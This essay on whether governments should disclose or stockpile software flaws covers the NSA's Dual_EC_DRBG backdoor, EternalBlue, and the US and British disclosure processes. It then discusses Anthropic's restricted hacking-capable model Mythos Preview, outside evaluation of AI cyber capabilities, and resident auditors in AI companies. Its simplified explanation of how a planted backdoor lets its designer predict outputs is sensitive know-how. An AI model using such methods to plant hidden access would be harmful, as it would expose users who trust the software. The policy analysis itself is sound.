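An attacker breaks into a program through a flaw, and the program's maker needs to know about the same flaw to repair it. A laboratory can keep a stock of anthrax and still give everyone the vaccine, but a government that reports a software flaw soon loses the attack. If it keeps the flaw secret to preserve the attack, everyone who runs the program stays exposed, including its own citizens. Handing the flaw to a separate custodian would not help, because the flaw would stay unrepaired for as long as the custodian kept it secret.

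An agency's choice to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret also leaves evidence. Software makers publish dated repairs, and leaks and lawsuits have revealed much of the rest. Outsiders can therefore sometimes work out how long an agency kept a flaw secret and what happened next, which they can rarely do for microbes or warheads.

The best-documented holder of software attacks is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and also protects the American government's most sensitive networks. Foreign officials and American hospitals often run the same software, so a flaw that helps the NSA collect intelligence also endangers its defensive mission. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

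### A weakened standard

In 2006 NIST, which sets the US government's encryption standards, approved several methods of generating random numbers. Encryption programs use these numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict them can read the messages. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was slower than the others and its numbers were less random. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen point out in *Dual EC* (2015) that its designer could also have chosen its fixed values to be able to predict everything it produced.

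To illustrate with small numbers, suppose the standard fixes two public values, P = 21 and Q = 3, and the generator starts with a secret number, 5. It outputs 5 × Q = 15 as its random number and uses 5 × P = 105 as its next secret. The designer made P seven times Q. Anyone who knows the 7 can multiply 15 by it to get 105, then predict every later number. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the 7 by dividing P by Q. The real standard used points on a curve, and nobody knows a practical way to find the hidden number from those, so only whoever chose the points would know it.

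In 2007 two Microsoft researchers described a possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers in a NIST standard, but NIST kept the method. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had put the back door there deliberately. The NSA has never confirmed this, but its director of research wrote in 2015 that it should have stopped supporting the method as soon as the researchers raised the problem.

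NIST withdrew the method in April 2014. According to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), few people had been using it because experts already distrusted it, but the affair damaged NIST's reputation as a neutral scientific agency. NIST's outside advisers found that it had ignored warnings in 2006 because it lacked expertise in some areas and trusted the NSA too much (Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*). NIST reported that the advisers told it to hire more cryptographers and work more openly. NIST was formally independent, with its own managers and budget, but it depended on the NSA to tell it whether the mathematics was sound.

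The distrust persisted in 2018, when delegates to the international standards organisation ISO rejected two other NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, though nobody had found a back door in either.

Other attackers also used Dual_EC. In 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, discovered that intruders had altered its software. The intruders did not need to build a back door, because the generator's design already had a place for one. Outside researchers concluded that the intruders had replaced one of the fixed values in Juniper's version, probably with one whose hidden number they knew.

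### The advice to split the agency

In December 2013, a review group President Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group reasoned that companies would more readily trust a defender that was not part of an organisation devoted mainly to spying. It also wanted the White House to supervise decisions about zero-day flaws, and thought the government should normally have them fixed.

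The government did not split up the NSA, and in February 2016 the agency announced that it would merge its defensive directorate with its much larger intelligence directorate. Its leaders argued that attackers and defenders need the same skills and learn from each other. The argument had merit, since people who break into networks for a living know which defences fail. But after the merger, an employee who wanted a flaw repaired worked for managers who were responsible for exploiting it.

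In 2019 the NSA set up a Cybersecurity Directorate under the same director as its intelligence-gathering arm. The following January, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital signatures and credited the NSA with reporting it. The agency can put defence first, but outsiders cannot tell how often it does, because they hear only about the flaws it discloses.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA attack on a part of Windows that shares files between computers. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used it for more than five years, that it produced a great deal of intelligence, and that some employees worried about what would happen if it got out.

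A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The agency then reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue in April. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used it to spread through more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June another program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and caused damage that the White House later put at $10 billion. The United States blamed Russia.

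The NSA was only partly responsible for the damage, because Microsoft had published a patch two months before WannaCry and the victims had not installed it. But if the agency had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would still have had it in 2017. The intelligence it gained in those years may have been very valuable, but the public cannot weigh it against the harm to hospitals.

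In the test for holding a design, the theft of the NSA's hacking tools counts under x, the added chance that the design escapes. Biological laboratories can point out that their stocks have rarely caused harm outside, but the NSA has been unable to say the same since 2017, when its stolen tools were used in damaging attacks.

### Voting on a flaw

The government already had a procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that officials created it in 2010 and kept its existence secret until 2014. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to Obama, told her that in the first few years only the NSA reviewed flaws, and did so internally. The White House published a new charter in November 2017, after demands for openness that followed the Shadow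 Brokers leak, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

Under the charter, an agency that finds a zero-day flaw submits a description and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the decision. If the agencies cannot agree, a board votes. Ten departments and agencies have seats on the board: Defense (which includes the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and the White House budget office. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.

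The board weighs four kinds of consideration:

- the defensive risk, including how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a repair
- the value of the flaw to intelligence, military operations and law enforcement, and whether something else would do the job
- the effect on the government's relations with companies
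- the effect on its relations with other countries.

If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency normally has seven business days to tell the maker. Otherwise the board reviews the flaw each year. If officials learn that criminals or a foreign government are using it, the board has one business day to reconsider. The board can also choose something in between, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or warning only some of the people at risk.

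This is a better division of duties than most biodefence programmes have managed. The finder cannot decide alone, and several voters have little use for a hacking tool. Its worst feature is that the NSA provides the secretariat, as the holder did in the Homeland Security review. This means the agency likely to submit the most flaws also handles everyone's submissions and keeps the records. The voters also depend on the finder's experts. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that even software makers struggle to judge the risk from a flaw, because they often do not know who has built their code into medical devices or banking machines.

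The exemptions are a bigger weakness. An agency that buys a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or gets it from a foreign government under a similar promise, doesn't have to submit it for a vote and only has to report that it acquired the flaw this way. Sellers who want to sell the same flaw to several customers have good reason to ask for such an agreement, and those flaws are the most likely to be known to others already.

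Nobody outside the government votes on the decisions or audits them. Congress requires a yearly report, part of it public, but only one public part, a single page long, had appeared when Zetter wrote in early 2025. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had withheld in earlier years. The intelligence agencies do not track how many the makers then repaired.

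Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that held in 2023, when the board disclosed 29 new flaws, it kept about three others secret. At that rate, the ten older flaws it also released that year would have taken more than three years to accumulate. The board may have released that many years' worth at once, or it may have kept more in the past than the percentage suggests. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the page does not give the number kept.

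The charter is only a policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zetter he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Healey and Daniel were still calling for changes to the process.

### The British process

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has the same two missions, and the National Cyber Security Centre is its defensive arm. In November 2018 GCHQ published its own process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. A panel of its technical experts considers each flaw, and a board takes the cases the panel cannot settle. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chairs the committee that oversees both. GCHQ starts by assuming it will disclose a flaw, and it reviews any it keeps secret at least once a year. Like the Americans, it makes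 exceptions, such as for flaws that a foreign partner has already considered and for products that nobody maintains any longer.

The decision therefore stays largely inside one agency, with no vote by a ministry of commerce or finance. But Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a staff of inspectors and access to secret files, reviews how GCHQ runs the process, a check the United States lacks. The commissioner began these reviews by agreement, and regulations later made them a formal duty.

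The judge reviews GCHQ's decisions afterwards but does not make them. Even so, GCHQ has to assume that somebody it did not choose may read the file. A country could combine the American board's wider participation in decisions with the more independent review of the British arrangement. Neither government publishes how many flaws it keeps.

### How long a secret lasts

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied about 200 zero-day flaws and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of them in a year. The flaws typically lasted about seven years. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of bugs and estimated a yearly rate of 15% or more. Researchers who hunt for bugs in public tend to look in the same places, which may explain much of the difference.

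If a rival has a 5.7% chance each year of finding a given flaw, the chance that it finds the flaw within five years is 25%. At 15% a year, the chance is 56%. An agency could reasonably decide to keep a valuable flaw at the lower rate. But if it keeps ten such flaws for five years and the discoveries are independent, there is a 95% chance that somebody finds at least one. A board that votes on one flaw at a time may never consider this combined risk.

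AI has made both estimates outdated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Nobody seems to have published a new rediscovery rate. As a rough illustration, the last two rows of the table multiply the old rates by 3.6, the ratio of May's count to the 2025 baseline.

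| Yearly chance that somebody else finds the flaw | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND, 2017) | 11% | 25% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, 2017) | 28% | 56% |
| 21% (illustrative) | 38% | 69% |
| 54% (illustrative) | 79% | 98% |

It also matters who finds the flaw first. If the maker does and repairs it, the agency loses a tool but nobody is harmed. Suppose a rival finds a flaw at a rate of 6% a year, and its maker finds and repairs it at 9%. The rival finds it first 40% of the time (6/15), and the flaw stays secret for nearly seven years on average. If AI makes both ten times as fast, the rival still finds it first 40% of the time, but the flaw stays secret for only about eight months, so the agency runs the same risk for much less intelligence. If the rival becomes ten times as fast but the maker only three times as fast, the rival finds it first 69% of the time.

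Fixing bugs seems to be slower than finding them. According to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished in August 2026, a Microsoft manager told a meeting in May that the company's engineers were in "a mad dash" to keep up with an AI model. The model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in one product, SharePoint, in a single month. Aspen Digital has likewise found that faster discovery has not led to faster repair.

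Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports that intelligence agencies' stockpiles are likely to lose value as defenders find the flaws in them. This strengthens the case for disclosure, because an agency gives up less by reporting a flaw that will not stay secret anyway, and can use AI to look for another. But an agency might instead hoard more flaws to make up for those it expects to lose. The change may also be smaller among the most capable states. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that the major signals intelligence nations have probably had similar abilities for years.

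The American government has responded with a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. According to Mayer Brown (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury to form it with the national cyber director, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, in voluntary cooperation with industry, and the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had promised too much, but that the programme might help organisations decide what to repair first.

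A central list of unpatched software flaws would interest the NSA's spies as much as its defenders. Companies will report flaws more readily if a binding rule bars every agency from using them before a fix is released, and if someone outside the NSA checks that agencies follow it.

### The company that chose its defenders

Private companies now face the same problem as the NSA, which both defends software and holds attacks against it. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology companies and about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their products first. It added $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security. By the time of the announcement, the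 model had found thousands of zero-day flaws, more than 99% of which had no fix, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of software flaws.

Anthropic, a private company, knew of thousands of unrepaired flaws, while the American government had disclosed 39 in one year. Anthropic's decisions about the flaws it knew of were not subject to a vote by ten agencies.

The case for restricting the model is strong. Defenders gain more from a head start because they have to repair every flaw that matters, while an attacker needs only one. The repairs also reach people who have no access to the model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in Firefox, and everyone who installs the update benefits. Mozilla said that human experts could have found all of them given enough time (The CyberWire), so a patient attacker could have too. One user said in Insurance Journal's *Fears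 of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the model needs less skilled instructions. If so, it would also help less skilled attackers.

Critics objected that Anthropic had both described the danger and chosen who would be protected from it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear what part humans had played in its results. CEPA attributes some of the alarm to a public relations campaign "intended to support regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the company that asks for them. *Policy Pulse* reports an objection that giving selected companies a defensive advantage might break antitrust law.

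Choosing large software makers was sensible, because their repairs protect the most people. But a company that chooses who benefits can favour its own customers, and a smaller software maker it leaves out may have no way to appeal. The arrangement for the redesigned proteins that Microsoft's team handed to IBBIS was better in this respect, because it had published rules and a committee outside the company.

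In June, Epoch AI tested the claim of danger using all the public evidence it could find. It separated finding a flaw from building a working attack on a known flaw, two skills that the announcement had combined. On about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

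The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of recorded flaws jumped when Glasswing began, but so did spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

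The warning was therefore justified for building attacks but unproven for finding flaws. Epoch AI's review was independent in that Anthropic did not direct it, but many of the test results came from AI companies, including Anthropic, and some tests were private. An outside analyst can recalculate such figures but may be unable to rerun the tests behind them.

The head start may also have been short. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that by mid-May, outside testing suggested OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing attacks. One company's restraint protects the public only while its competitors either cannot match the model or show the same restraint. Aspen Digital also says that models anyone can download were approaching the closed ones.

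The same questions apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and any other company with such a model. Somebody other than the company should measure the danger, the rules for access should be public, and the company should report every flaw it finds to the software's maker by a deadline. Government customers complicate the duty to report. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI*, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos, possibly for attacks on foreign networks. If that is right, software makers are using the model to close flaws while an intelligence agency uses it to exploit them. Any flaw the NSA finds this way should go to the ten-agency board, unless somebody decides that a contract with the company exempts it.

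### Evaluators inside the companies

Some researchers want outside evaluators to work inside AI companies permanently. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt to the most advanced AI research, including stationing full-time auditors from a verification authority in the companies most likely to break the rules. The paper cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, since it has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

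This is a good precedent for independence. Reactor owners pay fees that cover much of the commission's costs, but they cannot choose or dismiss inspectors or withhold the money. The commission also moves inspectors to another plant after several years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of AI as capable as people. It proposes that one team manage the risks and a separate team estimate them at each stage, with internal auditors examining both. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to refuse permission to train a new model. The teams and auditors would all belong to the project, so only the board might count as independent, depending on who appointed it.

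Resident evaluators would solve a problem that Epoch AI ran into, though neither author was writing about hacking models in particular. Mythos Preview had two versions, an early one and the stronger one that Glasswing's members received in April. Some outside tests had used the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. An evaluator inside the company would have known which version was which and could have tested the stronger one before the announcement.

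An evaluator with that much access also holds the design, so thieves could target the evaluator as well as the company. Suitable evaluators would be hard to find, since most people who can judge an AI model's hacking ability work for AI companies or intelligence agencies. According to *Policy Pulse*, the June executive order has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA run a classified test to decide which models count as dangerous. The NSA has the expertise, but it also wants to use these models, so it has an interest in who else may have them.

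Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to what the job requires. It is a government body that does not break into foreign networks, and it has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, which supported the more worrying half of Anthropic's claim. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, however, so a company that did not want its claims checked could decline to provide one.
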